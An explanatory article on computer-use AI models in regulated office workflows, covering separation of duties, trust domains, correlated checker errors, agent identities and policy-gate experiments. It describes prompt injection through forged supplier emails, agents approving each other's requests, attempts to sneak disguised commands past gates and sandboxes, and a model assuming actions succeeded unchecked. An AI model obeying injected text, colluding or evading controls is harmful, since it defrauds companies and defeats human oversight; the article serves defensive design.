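# Computer-use models in regulated processes: access control, change review and the separation between workflow engines and human operators

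## What do workflow engines, human operators and computer-use models each do?

Banks, insurers, drug manufacturers and public bodies do much of their office work in regulated processes, whose steps, records and approvals must satisfy a law, a supervisor or an auditor. They have traditionally split this work between workflow engines and human operators. A workflow engine is software that uses rules written in advance to move a case through fixed steps and determine who must act next. A human operator works in an application under their own login and is accountable for what they enter or approve.

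Computer-use models are AI models that receive screenshots and return clicks, keystrokes and other interface actions, so they can fill in the same forms and press the same buttons as a clerk. They complicate the split between workflow engines and human operators because they are software that takes the operator's place. Unlike a workflow engine, they don't follow a list of steps that someone wrote and approved beforehand.

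### A supplier changes its bank account

In a routine case, a supplier emails a company's accounts department and asks it to send future payments to a new bank account. The company has an unpaid invoice of 48,000 euros from that supplier.

1. The engine opens a case and places it in clerk A's queue. Clerk A reads the request, opens the supplier's record and enters the new account number.
2. The engine holds the change and passes the case to clerk B. Clerk B phones the supplier, using the number already on file and not one from the email, asks whether the request is genuine, and approves the change.
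3. Clerk A prepares the payment of the invoice. Any payment above 10,000 euros needs a second approver, meaning someone other than the clerk who prepared it, so the engine sends this one to clerk B too.
4. Clerk B approves, and the engine releases 48,000 euros to the new account.

The engine guarantees the order of these steps, so no money leaves before clerk B has approved. It also sends every payment above the limit to a second approver, even if the payment is marked urgent. Two cases with the same data take the same path. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), trained users in companies build such workflows by connecting prefabricated blocks in a graphical editor, and the workflows typically start on an event or a schedule and then run unattended. Because the rules exist before any case does, a reviewer can read them in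 advance and an auditor can check them afterwards.

However, the engine records only that someone logged in as clerk B pressed "Approve". It cannot check whether clerk B made the phone call, or whether the voice on the line belonged to the supplier. Those parts of the process depend on human judgement, such as noticing that the sender's address is one letter off or that the supplier's bookkeeper sounded surprised by the question. The human is also accountable. Clerk B's named login ties the approval to a person whom a manager or an auditor can question later, and clerk B knows this while deciding.

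### The controls that rest on this division

Access control is the set of rules about who may enter a system and what they may do there. In the example, it stops a marketing colleague who received a copy of the supplier's email from opening the supplier's record and changing the account number. Least privilege narrows access by giving each actor only the permissions its task needs. Clerk A may edit supplier records but may not release payments or change the 10,000 euro limit, so a thief who steals clerk A's password can enter a false account number but cannot send money to it.

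Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may control two conflicting steps of the same transaction, such as preparing and approving it. Suppose clerk A believes a forged email that gives a false account number for a supplier, or wrote the email. Clerk B still has to check the number, so she phones the real supplier and learns that nobody there asked for a change.

Change review applies to the process as a whole, while the other controls apply to the people and cases within it. People assess, test and approve a change before it reaches a production process, which handles real cases. If an administrator meant to raise the payment limit from 10,000 to 12,000 euros but typed 120,000, the engine would apply the wrong limit to every payment, and the 48,000 euro payment would go out without a second approver. A reviewer who tested the new limit with a sample payment would catch the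 error before it took effect.

Finally, an audit trail is a time-ordered record of who did what, and to which data. It helps the company explain a bad payment afterward, though it does not block one. If the supplier complains in March that its money never arrived, the trail shows which login entered the account number, which login approved it and when. The company then knows whom to ask about the phone call.

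All of these controls identify actors by their logins, so they work only to the extent that each login belongs to a different person who can judge independently. If clerk A uses clerk B's password to enter the second approval, the engine will still count two approvals, and the second will appear in the audit trail under the wrong name.

### RPA, the earlier software at the operator's screen

Robotic process automation (RPA) operated application screens well before AI models did, using scripts that follow fixed steps. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) traces RPA back to screen scrapers, which recorded a user's mouse interactions and replayed them. The same paper describes RPA as working "outside-in", meaning that the script uses the application's existing screens, so nobody has to change the application or build an application programming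 interface (API), a channel through which programs exchange data directly. This is most of RPA's appeal for a company with an old accounting system. An RPA script could do clerk A's first step by copying the account number from a request form, opening the supplier's record, pasting the number and saving.

Some of these scripts, called attended bots, assist a person, while unattended bots work without one. *Automated Discovery of Data Transformations for Robotic Process Automation* (2020) explains that an attended bot usually runs on the user's own machine, works in the same applications, and stops whenever the user interrupts it. The difference affects the audit trail, because an attended bot's entries will normally carry its user's login, while an unattended bot needs another account.

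A script uses selectors to find elements on a screen. *About Selectors*, documentation from UiPath, one of the large RPA vendors, defines a selector as a stored set of attributes of a screen element and of the elements that contain it. For example, the script might look for "the text box named IBAN in the window named Supplier record". This is more robust than clicking at a fixed position because it usually still works after someone moves the window, but it may fail if someone renames the box. UiPath attributes many failed automations to selectors that break after minor layout updates, changed element IDs or new labels, and Microsoft gives the example of a bot that broke each time a web form changed. The background section of *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), an experiment comparing RPA with autonomous agents in healthcare, lists the same weakness.

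In a regulated process, a script that stops is a nuisance but fairly safe, because the case goes back to a person. One definition collected in a literature review, *Robotic Process Automation* (2020), includes human handling of exceptions as part of RPA. A script that fails usually stops, but not always. *UFO2* (2025), a paper on desktop agents, warns that reordering buttons or relabelling menus can "silently break" a script. For instance, a script that pastes the account number into the third field of a form may keep running after an update inserts a new field above it, and so put the number in the wrong field. It would make the same mistake in every case, though, which makes the mistake easier to find and trace.

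RPA vendors have started to make their fixed steps more flexible. UiPath now offers "semantic" selectors, which match an element by its apparent purpose, but advises against using them as the primary method where a test must verify a fixed structural path. Computer-use models involve the same trade-off between flexibility and fixed steps, to a greater degree.

### The computer-use loop

A computer-use model operates a computer through a harness, software that takes screenshots, carries out the model's actions and can block or log them. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* compares the harness to hands on the keyboard and mouse. The model uses the screenshots to work out the application's state and plan the next step.

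If a model took over clerk A's data entry, one run would go roughly as follows:

1. The harness sends the model a task in plain language, such as "enter the new account number from this request in the supplier's record".
2. The model often asks for a screenshot before anything else. The harness captures the screen and returns the image.
3. The model reasons about what the image shows and what should happen next, and returns an action: a click at certain pixel coordinates, some text to type, a key to press.
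4. The harness carries out the action, captures the screen again and sends back the new image.
5. The two repeat this until the model stops requesting actions, or until the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

The model chooses each action, and the harness carries it out. Because the harness is ordinary software, a company can write fixed rules into it, as it does with a workflow engine, and those rules apply whatever the model returns. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the equivalent guide for developers who use the Claude models, lists 17 such actions, from clicking and dragging to zooming in on small text. Developers can withhold any of them. But the actions are general. "Left click" covers both opening a menu and approving a payment, and a rule that separates the two needs information about what is under the cursor.

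The model also relies mainly on the screenshots it receives to detect the results of its actions. Anthropic cautions that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after each step and evaluate the outcome. Without that check in clerk A's task, the model could treat an account number as saved when the form had rejected it.

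Early versions of OpenAI's tool returned one action at a time. OpenAI and Anthropic now both let the model return several at once, which the harness runs in order. A single response could therefore tell the harness to click on the account field, type the new number and click "Save". The click on "Save" is the commit, the moment an action takes lasting effect in the system of record. Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to place the check before each action runs, because a batch can complete a multistep operation within one turn. In this example, a check made only between turns would come after the new number had been saved.

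RPA scripts and computer-use models respond differently when the screen changes. If an update renames "IBAN" to "Account number", the script's selector may find nothing, whereas the model will probably read the new label and continue. If the update also adds a warning, such as "This supplier's details changed today. Continue?", an RPA script with no step for this dialog would usually stop, and a person would look at the case. A computer-use model can read the warning and click "Continue". OpenAI includes third-party "are you sure?" warnings among the things that a user's initial instruction may authorise the agent to accept. Human review that used to happen only because the script stopped now has to be designed into the process.

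The model's flexibility also makes its work somewhat less repeatable. Microsoft warns in its guidance on the computer-use tool it sells that the same task might yield different outcomes depending on visual or timing changes. Completion rates have improved a great deal. In Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Build production agents with computer use, the Skills API*, a customer working in healthcare and insurance systems without APIs reports that completion reached 100 percent and that its longest claims workflow fell from 32 minutes to 13. This is an impressive result, though one the vendor chose to publish. But completion rates only count finished cases, and two finished cases may have taken different routes through the application, so testing one route provides little evidence about the other.

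### From public beta to general availability

These products are about two years old. Anthropic released computer use to developers as a public beta on 22 October 2024. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called it experimental and recommended starting with low-risk tasks. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, on 23 January 2025. *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which introduced the underlying model, described Operator as a research preview for paying users in the United States. OpenAI's policy, set out in the *Operator System Card* (2025), required the agent to refuse banking transactions and to ask the user before completing a purchase or sending an email.

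Microsoft dates the public preview of the technology in Copilot Studio, its product for building company agents, to 27 May 2025. The technology became generally available there on 13 May 2026, when Microsoft announced it in *Computer-using agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio are now generally available* (Lazrek, 2026). That date is sometimes given as 26 May, which is when Microsoft published *New and improved* (2026), a round-up that links to the earlier post. Anthropic's tool left beta on the company's own API on 19 August 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*).

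Microsoft's computer-use tool is generally available, but Microsoft still states that it is not intended for making financial transactions. That rules out using it to release the 48,000 euros. It is less clear whether the restriction covers clerk A's first step, because typing an account number into a supplier's record moves no money but determines where the next payment goes.

The products also keep the workflow engine. Since May 2026, Microsoft has offered a preview feature that embeds computer-using agents in multi-step workflows alongside approvals and business rules. Its showcase customer is Graebel, an employee relocation company whose in-house platform had no API support. Graebel's agent interprets incoming emails, checks requests against business rules, enters them through the platform's screens, and escalates exceptions through workflows. The engine keeps its role, but the model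 now does some of the checking. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* mentions platforms that go further, with agent blocks that route incoming messages to the responsible member of staff, a job the engine's written rules used to do.

In the supplier example, a model could do clerk A's job, clerk B's job or, if nobody prevents it, both. The table compares the model with the three other ways of doing the work.

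| | Workflow engine | RPA script | Human operator | Computer-use model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step? | Whoever wrote the rules, in advance | Whoever wrote the script, in advance | The person, within the engine's routing | The model, from one screenshot to the next |
| Whose login is used? | A system account | The user's if attended, usually a separate account if unattended | Their own | Whichever account the session runs under |
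| Does the same input give the same action? | Yes | Yes, while the screen stays the same | Not always | Not always |
| What happens when the screen changes? | Usually nothing, as it works on case data | It usually stops, but may carry on wrongly | The person adapts or asks a colleague | It usually adapts, but may misread the screen or accept a warning |
| Who answers for the result? | The owner of the process | The owner of the script | The operator, by name | Nobody, until the organisation names a person |

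## Can one model end up both preparing and approving the same transaction?

Yes, and the workflow engine will probably not detect it. The engine compares logins, so if one model prepares the 48,000-euro payment in clerk A's session in the morning and approves it in clerk B's session in the afternoon, the engine registers two users and releases the money.

### What the rule requires

Write prep(t) for the party that prepares a transaction t, and appr(t) for the party that approves it. Separation of duties requires that

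prep(t) ≠ appr(t), for every transaction t.

If t is the 48,000 euro payment, prep(t) is clerk A and appr(t) is clerk B.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* called this principle separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different parties can hold the keys. The passage, reproduced in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005), allows "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals" as key holders, so a program could hold a key from the start. With two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" should be enough to open the lock. This is a useful standard for models, and an arrangement fails it if one forged email deceives both key holders, even if they use separate logins.

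Clark and Wilson applied separation of duty to fraud and error in business in a 1987 paper. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) summarises their proposal as splitting every operation into parts and having a different person carry out each one. In the 1987 version, each user may run only a fixed set of programs, so nobody who can prepare payments can ever approve one. This is called static separation. Dynamic separation allows the same person to prepare some transactions and approve others, as long as they never do both for the same transaction.

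Nash and Poland thought that static separation was too rigid for real offices. In their example, a purchasing officer who normally verifies invoices may type them in when there is a backlog and he has nothing else to do, but he never verifies an invoice he typed in himself. To enforce this, they proposed giving each invoice a label with one slot for each type of step. When someone completes a step, the system writes their user ID into that step's slot and then refuses to let the same ID perform any other step on that invoice.

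A company that lets a model help wherever the queue is longest relies on dynamic separation, and account IDs are a weak safeguard for it. If the company runs ten copies of the model under ten logins, one copy can prepare a transaction and another can approve it, and the check passes because their IDs differ. Static separation is easier to enforce here because an administrator can withhold approval rights from every account that a model uses.

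The company also has to decide what counts as one transaction. Suppose the model enters a supplier's new account number and clerk B approves it. Clerk A then prepares a payment to that supplier, and the model approves it. If the system treats the supplier record and the payment as separate items, each passes the check because different parties prepared and approved it. But the model has entered the payment's destination and approved its release. A label that follows the whole case would show that the model had acted in both steps.

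Rules that are too strict also cause problems. Nash and Poland warned that staff will borrow each other's passwords when only one person who can approve is in the office, as may happen at lunchtime. Their remedy was to let a second authorised user redo the earlier step and take over responsibility for it, which frees the first user to approve. A model that is always available makes borrowing passwords more tempting, because it can work in the absent colleague's session without anyone having to be there.

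### Three arrangements that pass the username check

The simplest failure occurs when one model works in two sessions. Suppose the accounts department connects a model to clerk A's desktop to enter supplier changes, and some months later a different manager connects the same model to clerk B's desktop to clear the approval queue. When a forged email arrives, the model treats it as genuine and enters the false account number in clerk A's session. In clerk B's session, it then opens a complete record and approves it without anyone phoning the supplier.

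A more careful company might set up two agents (models that pursue a task on their own through a harness) and give them different logins. The agents may still have a great deal in common. If both run on the same model, a forgery that one misreads is likely to get past the other. If their shared instructions mark emails from a certain address as already verified, both will skip the check. And if one administrator can rewrite both agents' instructions, that administrator is in effect both the preparer and the approver.

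The third arrangement keeps a human approver. The model prepares the payment and writes a short summary for clerk B, saying that the supplier confirmed the new account by phone and that the invoice matches the order. Clerk B reads it and approves. She is a different party from the model by any definition, but everything she knows about the case came from the model. If the phone call never took place, she couldn't tell from the summary, and she would approve the payment however carefully she read it.

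### Who controls each step

These arrangements pass because the engine checks which username took each step. It would be better to check who controlled the step. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) develop a method for this in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* Their basic unit is the trust domain, which is everything one party effectively controls through shared administration, update rights, keys or organisational command. Two servers with the same administrator usually belong to one trust domain, while two parts of a single device can belong to different ones if different parties control their code and keys.

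For the supplier payment, the method would go roughly as follows:

1. Name the event to protect. This is the moment the payment posts to the ledger, and not the moment someone clicks "Approve".
2. List every way of making that event happen. The list includes the normal procedure and also the exceptional powers, such as resetting a password, updating the software or overriding a block.
3. For each way, list what it needs: a login, an approval, a key, a decision.
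4. Replace each item with the trust domain that controls it, and strike out duplicates.
5. Keep the smallest sets of domains that remain. Each is a group that can make the payment happen without anyone else's agreement.

If one of those sets has a single member, that party can move the money alone, even if the workflow diagram shows otherwise. The rule from the start of this section must therefore be stricter, so that no single trust domain may be sufficient for t.

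Wu and colleagues apply the method to an AI agent that makes a bank transfer. They compare two systems with the same four components and sequence of steps, so a diagram of the components would look the same for both. In one, the agent, the policy service that authorises it and the interface to the ledger are under common control, so the smallest set of domains needed for the transfer is that one domain. In the other, a separate party runs the final check, including its rules and updates, so the transfer needs both domains.

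Their payment example is closer to the supplier case. A company requires approval from two of three approvers. If one identity team can recover all three approvers' credentials, any two approvals meet the requirement but count as only one independent party. The same reasoning applies to three agents that have separate logins but the same owner.

Under the paper's test, an approver is independent of the preparing side if that side, acting alone, cannot change the approver's rules, supply everything the approver's decision rests on, switch the approval off, or get the payment out by a path that avoids it. Two agents with one administrator fail because the administrator can change the approver's rules. Clerk B fails when she relies on the model's summary, even though she has her own login and her own judgement, because the preparing side supplies everything she bases her decision on. She would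 pass if she phoned the supplier, because the preparing side doesn't control what the supplier's bookkeeper tells her.

The method's results depend on the list in step 2, because a forgotten maintenance account can turn two domains into one. Employees of Havenlon, a security company, wrote the paper, and their analysis of the company's own protocol shows that exceptional powers can reduce the number of trust domains needed. The normal route needs five, while a route that starts by replacing a certificate needs three. The method also doesn't measure shared mistakes. Two companies could run their agents under entirely separate administration, and both agents could still misread the same forged email because the companies bought the same model.

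### How much a second checker adds

A second checker is useful because it catches what the first one missed, but it quickly becomes less useful as the two make more of the same mistakes. Suppose the preparer and the approver each miss 5 percent of forged requests. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent, of forgeries, which is 25 out of every 10,000.

If the misses are correlated, the probability is

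P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the miss rate of each checker and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The first term is what independence would give. The second is the covariance: a miss is an event that either happens or doesn't, so its variance is p(1 − p), and ρ sets how much of that variance the two checkers share. With ρ = 0.5 the result is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.02625, or about 2.6 percent. Now roughly 260 of the 10,000 forgeries get through, more than ten times as many as before. At ρ = 1 the second checker misses exactly what the first one missed, and all 500 get through.

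An independent approver catches 95 percent of the forgeries that the preparer misses. An approver whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the preparer's catches only 47.5 percent of them, although its overall miss rate is still 5 percent. A company that tested each agent separately would find that each misses 5 percent of forgeries, but would not learn how many get past both.

How large is ρ for real models? Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use the same formula for AI systems that audit other AI systems, and draw on an earlier measurement of language models acting as judges. Nine judges from seven model families turned out to carry about as much information as two independent votes. The standard conversion is

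effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which gives a correlation of about 0.44 for nine judges worth two. If that figure carried over to the supplier case, two checkers with 5 percent miss rates would both miss about 2.3 percent of forgeries. That is a large "if". The judges were scoring generated text, not payment requests, and Ghanem and Al-Bander call the transfer indicative only. The judges also came mostly from different vendors, so one would expect two copies of the same model to do worse.

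The conversion formula also limits what a company can gain by adding more checkers of the same kind. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of them is worth more than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander explain the limit with a model borrowed from reliability engineering. Let γ be the probability that something the checkers share, such as the underlying model, makes all of them miss an error together, and let q be the probability that a checker misses it for reasons of its own. The chance that an error escapes k checkers is then

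γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ.

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving γ as a floor. For a 10 percent miss rate and the correlation measured among the nine judges, γ could be as high as 4.6 percent, whereas two truly independent checkers would together miss 1 percent. In that case, adding one independent checker would be better than adding any number of similar ones. But 4.6 percent is only the largest value that fits the data, and the true floor might be near zero. Estimating it would require measurements on panels of three or more checkers, because measurements on pairs are not enough.

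Using different vendors doesn't guarantee independence either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 versions of a program, written separately to the same specification, failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for everyone, and a fraudster can choose the input. An email written to deceive a particular model may be likely to deceive every copy of it, whatever the average correlation on ordinary mistakes. For a payment process, the relevant number is therefore the correlation on deliberate forgeries, which a company would have to measure with forged requests of its own.

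### Grades of independence

Control and shared mistakes are separate problems, and the summary written for clerk B raises a third, which is where the evidence comes from. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of the three, which they call principal independence (who controls the auditor), substrate independence (what technical components the auditor shares with the system it audits) and evidence independence (who could have altered the records).

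| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What does the auditor share with the audited system? | Where does the evidence come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its own operators | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | Logs that the provider controls |
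| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud provider | Signed records that an outside party has witnessed |
| 3 | A third party with enforceable rights of access | No trained component, and a separate path to the data | Records from hardware that proves which code ran |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to defeat only one. An auditor appointed by a regulator scores 3 for control, but its overall grade is 0 if it uses the audited company's own model and relies on that model's account of events. If a vendor won't disclose what its product is built on, the substrate grade cannot exceed 1.

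The paper's worked case is an agent that matches invoices against purchase orders and flags exceptions. In one configuration, an internal audit team checks it with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. This configuration scores (1, 0, 1), so its grade is 0, even though it looks respectable. If a hidden instruction in a supplier's note made the first agent suppress an exception, the same note would tend to work on the second. If an operator rewrote the logs afterwards, neither the team nor its agent could tell.

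Ghanem and Al-Bander then calculate what share of the first agent's missed faults each kind of audit would find. The internal audit finds 5.9 percent in two of four fault classes and none in the other two. An external firm that runs the same model family on tamper-evident records finds 8.9 percent in its worst class. An internal team with a different model, a fixed-rule checker and records from attested hardware finds 51.6 percent. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs rather than measuring them, including the assumption that 90 percent of a same-family auditor's misses have a shared cause. Varying two of the inputs moves the 5.9 percent figure between 2.0 and 15.7 percent. The comparison between the external firm and the internal team is still useful because companies tend to equate independence with hiring outsiders, while in this calculation an external firm with the same model finds fewer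 of the missed faults than an internal team with a different one.

The overall grade is coarse. Among the configurations with grade 1, calculated worst-case detection ranges from 0 to 51.6 percent, so a company choosing between two of them needs to look at all three numbers.

The grades were designed for audits, but they fit an approval step quite well. An approving agent that runs on the preparing agent's model and reads the preparing agent's notes gets 0 for substrate and 0 for evidence. Giving it a different login changes neither grade. Clerk B does well on both because she shares no trained component with the model and gets her evidence by phoning the supplier.

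### Separate agents at the compliance boundary

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports that Microsoft's guidance on adopting AI agents nevertheless recommends several agents rather than one where a process crosses a compliance boundary. The guidance gives the example of financial services, where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. One good reason for this is that least privilege can apply to each agent separately, so the preparing agent cannot release money even if a forged email takes over its instructions. Another is that separate agents leave separate audit trails.

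The objection is that agents can approve one another's requests. Jing cites an industry analysis by the risk company Kovrr, which observes that a person cannot approve their own request, whereas "Agents can, by routing through each other." The preparing agent might send the approving agent its request with a persuasive explanation of why it is in order, and the approving agent might agree because it reads that explanation as part of its input. The record would show two parties, but the preparing agent would in effect have approved its own work.

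The objection is strongest when the approver is a model that reads free text written by the preparer. It is much weaker if the approver receives only the transaction's fields and obtains its own evidence, and weaker still if the approver is not a model. So separate agents are worth having for least privilege, but a company shouldn't count them as two independent parties until it has checked what they share.

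### An experiment with four roles

Jing tested a design in which fixed code approves actions. The design puts four roles between an AI agent and the computer's operating system. A planner drafts actions. A policy gate, which is ordinary software with 17 written rules, allows each action, denies it or refers it to a person. An executor with the necessary privileges rechecks the gate's approval and carries out only approved actions. An auditor reviews the record of these steps on a schedule. The agent cannot modify the gate, its rules or the record.

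The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get a disguised forbidden action past the rules, 31 attempts to tamper with or reuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rule file. Jing ran them against eight variants of the system, from an agent that executes everything directly to the complete design.

For comparison, three commercial models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) were told in writing to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, but had no gate. They judged 150 cases five times each. Overall, they permitted 78.1 percent of the dangerous operations and 94.7 percent of the disguised ones. These are Jing's headline results, which count a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that the same agent would answer it. The models would have done better if an independent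 person had answered, but the assumption is quite accurate for a single agent working unattended, which is the situation in which one model fills both roles. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times in only 49 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

The gate did much better on the disguised attempts. Of the 117 that could run, 98.3 percent succeeded under direct execution. A simple gate that checks the text of each command reduced this to 43.6 percent, and the full four-role design reduced it to 30.8 percent. Adding an operating-system sandbox, which restricts what a program can change whatever the gate allows, reduced it to 7.7 percent in the deployed version.

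Separating the four roles and checking each action still let almost a third of the disguised attempts succeed. Jing acknowledges that a substantial part of the protection came from the sandbox, a restriction underneath the roles. In an accounts department, the equivalent would be a limit in the accounting system or at the bank that holds even after approval, such as a block on payments to any account less than a few days old.

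The 7.7 percent comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves, not from running every case. When Jing ran a subset on the real system, 5 of the 66 attempts with usable results (7.6 percent) took effect. The model had predicted none of those five, which makes the close match between the two rates less reassuring. Only one of the five was a clear escape from the sandbox. In a separate comparison of 88 attempts with the sandbox on and off, 45 succeeded only with it off, and none succeeded only with it on.

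With this protection, the deployed version refused 6 of the 54 normal tasks, or 11.1 percent, while the three models with only an instruction blocked between 0 and 3.3 percent of a smaller sample. The gate refused none of the 54 tasks. All six refusals came from the sandbox, whose list of where the agent could write differed from the gate's. Aligning the two lists better might prevent many of these refusals.

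Running the attacks also exposed four defects that Jing had not found by reviewing the design. One directly affects separation of duties. The first version of the gate checked only what the agent said it would do, so the agent could get approval for one file and then substitute another. Once the executor verified the exact contents just before running them, the system blocked 90.3 percent of tampering attempts, up from 61.3 percent. Another defect let the agent reuse an old approval, until Jing made each approval valid only once.

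In the notation used earlier, the approver had approved t, but the system had carried out a different transaction, t′. The condition prep(t) ≠ appr(t) held but gave no protection. In the supplier example, this would be like clerk B approving a payment to the old account and the account number changing before the money left.

In *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) also argue that assigning roles does not tie a payment approval to the exact action that a machine generated. In their prototype, separate software with fixed rules checks each proposed transaction and issues a single-use token for that specific amount, recipient and payment channel. They simulated 36 attacks, including altered recipients, excessive amounts, missing approvals and reused tokens. An agent with direct access let all 36 through, and a version with the checks in the agent's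 own software layer let 20 through. The separate software accepted none, and all three versions accepted the eight legitimate transactions. The tests used no live model, and a mandatory check will stop the attacks it was written to stop, so the results show that the mechanism works as designed but do not estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

Jing's experiment has two limitations for computer-use models. It excluded collusion between agents, so it does not resolve the objection that agents may approve one another's actions. It also tested commands on a single Windows machine, not clicks on a screen. The gate could read what a command would do, or receive a typed description of the operation and its target, but the coordinates of a click do not identify the supplier or the amount. A company that wants this kind of check on the 48,000 euro payment would probably have to place it inside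 the accounting application, behind the "Approve" button, where the account number and the amount are available as data.

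## Whose authority does the model use once it is logged in?

A computer-use model acts with the rights of whichever account opened its session. If a model takes over the mouse and keyboard after clerk A has logged in to the accounting application, the application attributes every click to clerk A and permits whatever clerk A's role permits. The choice of account therefore determines much of what access control can achieve.

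### Four choices of account

The model can work in the user's own session, as an attended RPA bot does. It can use the credentials of the person who built the agent, so everyone who runs the agent acts with the builder's access. It can use a service account, a login that belongs to no particular person and that several automations often share. Or the company can give the agent its own identity and delegate narrow, short-lived rights to it.

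| Account | What can the application see? | What can it restrict? | How does the company revoke access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own session | The user's name, whether the user or the model clicked | Only what it restricts for that user | It ends the session, or disables the user's account, which also stops the person from working |
| Builder's credentials | The builder's name, whoever started the run | Only what it restricts for the builder | It disables the builder's login, which stops every agent that relies on it |
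| Shared service account | The account's name, but not which automation acted | The account's rights, which must be wide enough for every automation that shares it | It changes the password, which interrupts all of those automations |
| Agent's own identity | The agent and, where it acts for someone, that user too | The rights of this one agent, with an expiry date | It disables the identity or lets the rights expire, and other agents keep working |

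An agent that uses its builder's credentials can give people rights they were never meant to have. Suppose a colleague in IT who administers the accounting application builds the agent under his own login and shares it with the accounts department. Clerk A is not allowed to change the 10,000 euro limit, but can now ask the agent to change it. The application will accept the change because the IT colleague has that right, and the audit trail will record it under his name even if he was away at the time.

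Entra, Microsoft's system for managing logins and access rights, can give an agent its own identity through Entra Agent ID. Administrators create agent identities from a template called a blueprint. Microsoft says they can then apply one access policy to every agent made from it, withdraw a permission from the whole group, or disable the group. A new identity starts with limited permissions and can receive more through access packages, which are bundles of rights that Microsoft describes as auditable and time-bound. An agent identity can also have a human sponsor, who is accountable for its purpose and can disable or delete it. Collab365's *Copilot Studio agents now receive Entra identities*, which summarises a Microsoft page updated in July 2026, reports that new Copilot Studio agents get such an identity automatically.

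Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) lists three ways for such an agent to sign in: under its own identity, on behalf of a user, or through a user account of its own. To act on behalf of clerk A, the agent needs a token, a temporary digital pass that states what its holder may do. According to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, clerk A signs in through another application and consents. That application passes clerk A's token to the agent's side, which exchanges it for one the agent can use. The agent can then do no more than clerk A is allowed to do, and the permissions delegated to the agent can restrict it further.

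Compass Security also points out that a thief who steals the blueprint's credentials may be able to act as every agent made from it, because the blueprint holds the credentials while the individual agent identities hold the permissions. This matters for separation of duties if a company creates its preparing agent and its approving agent from the same blueprint. The application would see two identities, but whoever controls the blueprint's credentials could act as both. The two agents would then belong to one trust domain under the test that Wu and colleagues proposed.

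Old applications are harder to fit into this scheme. Companies often buy computer use for software that has no API, and such software may accept only a username and password typed into a login window. The agent then logs in as an ordinary user, whatever identity it has in Entra. The nearest substitute for a distinct agent identity is a separate account for each agent, with the narrowest role the application offers.

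### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Even the narrowest role usually permits much more than one task requires. Any supplier might change its bank, so clerk A's role covers every supplier record. If the company has 2,000 suppliers, a session opened to edit one record can edit all 2,000. The model holds these extra permissions, called ambient authority, merely because it runs inside a session that is already logged in.

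Human operators have ambient authority too, and companies have mostly tolerated it. Clerk A has little reason to open another supplier's record, would have to explain doing so later, and can edit only a limited number of records in an afternoon. A model that has misunderstood its task doesn't have the same reasons to avoid other records, and it can work through the supplier list overnight.

Ambient authority also makes possible a confused deputy, which is a program that someone tricks into using its own rights on their behalf. Norm Hardy introduced the term in a 1988 article about a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user who lacked that permission told the compiler to write its output to the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing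 data.

In the supplier case, the model is the deputy. Suppose a fraudster emails a request to change one supplier's account number, and adds that two affiliated companies have moved to the same bank and need the same update. The fraudster has no login, but if the model treats the added sentence as part of its task (a case of prompt injection), it edits the other two records as well. The application allows this because it checks only whether clerk A's account may edit those records, not who wanted the edits.

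Personal agents raise the same problem outside the company's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) reports that OpenAI has opened its agents, called Dots, to $20-a-month subscribers. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. If clerk A connected a work mailbox to such an agent, the agent could answer suppliers with clerk A's authority, and the accounts department might not know an agent was involved.

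A session can expose far more than a task uses. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference for desktop tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that covers browsers, office programs and other applications. It counted files and system calls (requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or send data). An unrestricted machine exposed more than 400 system calls and more than 100,000 files. The tasks used roughly a quarter of those system calls and orders of magnitude fewer files, whether a person or an agent did them.

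The TClone system copies a live desktop so that an agent can work in the copy. To narrow what the copy exposes, Huang and colleagues record which files, devices and system calls an application uses while a person operates it, and allow the agent only those. The operating system enforces the list, so the limits apply whatever the model does, and a malicious agent cannot write its own permissions. But the recordings are incomplete, because agents also use tools such as Python scripts that people doing the same task do not, and tasks such as installing software need irregular access that no standard profile covers.

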